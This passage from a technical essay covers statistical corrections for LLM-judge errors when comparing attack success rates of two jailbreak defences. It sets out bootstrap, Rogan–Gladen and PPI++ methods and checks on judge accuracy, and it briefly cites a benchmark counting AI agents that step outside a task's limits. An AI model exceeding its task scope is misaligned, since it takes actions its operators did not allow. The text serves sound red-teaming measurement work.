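A corrected gap depends on which prompts were in the test and which outputs people labelled, and the cluster bootstrap can account for both. In each round, the evaluator resamples the test behaviours as before, keeping the judge's verdicts on A and B together. The evaluator also resamples the behaviours in the calibration set, keeping each human label with the judge's verdict on that output. The evaluator then recalculates the error rates or λ, both corrected rates and the gap.

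Fiedler uses this procedure with single questions instead of behaviours. Recalculating the error rates in every round includes their uncertainty in the margin. If the evaluator calculated them once and treated them as exact, the margin for A and B would shrink from about 11 points to 8, which would overstate the evidence.

If the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same behaviours, the evaluator should include both kinds of output each time a behaviour is drawn. With few labels, some draws may contain no harmful outputs or give a J close to zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then undefined or absurdly large. Such draws suggest there are too few labels, so the evaluator should report how many occurred instead of silently dropping them.

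### When shared error rates reverse the answer

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them saves labelling, but it is risky in a comparison. When the same error rates are used to adjust both success rates, the FPR cancels and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. If J is positive, dividing by it can enlarge the gap but never reverse it, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

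Fiedler tested this on exam questions rather than safety outputs. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it was correct. The answer key gave the true results. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets, when Mistral Large was the judge.

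| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Maths (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the error in the estimated lead. Estimating separate error rates for each model took twice as many labels and gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and put the right model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so PPI++ relied mostly on the labelled questions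 for Gemma, and an unlucky random sample of those questions would have skewed the estimate directly.

Li found the same danger when reusing judge error rates measured on an old agent for its successor. Correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of this increase may be noise, because dividing by J magnifies sampling error in the measured rates even when the judge treats both versions alike.

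### Checking J for each defence

Fiedler proposes two checks to make before trusting a corrected comparison. The evaluator should report J for each system, with an interval, because corrections become unstable when J is low. The evaluator should also report the difference in J between the systems, with its interval. If that interval excludes zero, using the same judge error rates for both systems is not defensible. Fiedler sets no pass mark for either figure and treats both as warning signs.

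In biology, both checks clearly indicated a problem. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to −0.13. In maths, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The interval for the difference just included zero, but the shared correction still gave strong support for a difference in the wrong direction.

An interval that includes zero may only mean that there are too few labels. J is 0.85 for A and 0.60 for B. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled outputs per defence, the interval for the difference runs from 0.12 to 0.38, which is a clear warning that the judge's errors are uneven. With 20 of each, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.53 and includes zero, even though the uneven errors account for 7 of the 8 points.

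Equal values of J don't guarantee that a shared correction will work either. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is 0.6 for both systems (0.76 − 0.16 and 0.90 − 0.30), but a shared correction would widen the false 14-point gap to 23 points. Evaluators should therefore also compare the systems' TPRs and FPRs separately.

### Three approaches compared

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it allows the true rate of harm to differ between the calibration set and the test. An evaluator can measure the judge's error rates on a calibration set with many harmful outputs and apply them to a test where harm is rare. PPI would be biased here. But the Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes that the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets, which is doubtful if the calibration outputs come from another model, defence or attack.

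They also show how to divide the labelling between harmful and harmless outputs. After a small pilot with about ten of each, the best ratio of harmless to harmful outputs is roughly (1/ASR − 1) × √(FPR/(1 − TPR)). This ratio is about 1.6 for A, and would be about 13 for a measured success rate of 5% with the same error rates. The approximation works best for an accurate judge.

Chen and colleagues assume instead that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs in the test. Under that assumption, they prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. They tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with 10% of the answers labelled. The 90% intervals for the win rate, which can range from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide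 with Rogan–Gladen.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), who are not the *PANDAGUARD* team, add limits on the judge's error rates. Their method finds the true success rate, TPR and FPR that best fit the labelled and unlabelled data together, but it only considers TPR and FPR values inside 75% intervals estimated from the labels. This prevents a few odd labels from pushing the estimate towards implausible error rates, but it introduces some bias when the real error rates lie outside the limits.

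They tested the method on unsafe outputs from Alpaca-7B, so their study is the most relevant of the three to attack success rates. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, roughly the same reduction as 10% more labels would give. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The study estimated single rates, so it does not show whether the bias would cancel out when two defences are compared.

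| Method | Main assumption | Labels needed for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | The judge has the same TPR and FPR on both defences | One set, reusable |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates (Lee and colleagues) | Each defence's error rates are the same in calibration and test | One set per defence, with enough harmful outputs in each |
| PPI++ (Chen and colleagues) | The labelled outputs are a random sample of each defence's test outputs | One random sample per defence |
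| Bounded error rates (Shen and colleagues) | As for PPI++, and the real error rates lie within the limits | One random sample per defence, possibly smaller |

For most comparisons of two defences, PPI++ with labels on the same prompts is the safest default. The first method takes the least work, but its assumption is the most likely to fail when a defence changes how a model writes.

When the question is only whether one defence stays below a fixed limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the rate. If B's true rate must stay below 30%, its judged rate must stay below 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 23%. B's judged rate of 22% is under that limit, but much too close to it for 200 prompts to establish whether B's true rate is below 30%.

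### When to label the outputs by hand

Before correcting for judge error, an evaluator should compare the number of labels the correction needs with the number of test outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction for A and B used 400 labelled outputs and gave the gap a standard error of 5.7 points. The example has only 400 test outputs. Labelling those instead would remove the judge's errors and give a standard error of about 2.9 points, if the true outcomes overlap as much as the judge's verdicts did. This would take one person about 13 hours at two minutes per output. For a test of a few hundred prompts, labelling every test output is usually better than correcting the judge's results.

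Larger tests need a comparison between the methods. Lee and colleagues worked out when a fixed number of labels gives a more precise estimate through the Rogan–Gladen correction than through simply averaging the labels, assuming an unlimited supply of judged outputs. For a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs:

- below about 85% accuracy, averaging the labels is always better;
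- at 90% accuracy, the correction is better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%;
- at 95%, it is better only between 6% and 94%.

Strong defences often have success rates below these ranges. The correction would be worthwhile for A but not for B under the general version of the same condition, because the judge misses too many of B's harmful responses. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on chatbot preferences met the condition, although one judge did on an easier benchmark.

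In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is never less precise than averaging the same human labels, but the gain can be too small to matter. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, PPI++ can at most match the precision of averaging 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels. For A, with a true rate of 29.4%, that limit is 3.5 times as many. If the true rate were 2% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the limit would be only 1.3 times, because most flagged outputs would be false alarms. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise found only a marginal improvement from PPI++ when the judge's preferences were weakly correlated with people's. By a rough calculation, a simple interval from the 41 to 49 labels alone in Chen and colleagues' chatbot data would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals.

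When harm is rare and the test is too large to label completely, people can label every flagged output and a random sample of the passed ones. The two-term precision formula then gives the rate directly. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, used a similar design to check its judge. An expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 passed runs, all of which had failed an automatic check. The expert found real violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the passed runs. With only 50 passed runs labelled, the true share of violations among passed runs could still be as high as 7%. The paper reports the corrected rates beside the raw ones, so readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.
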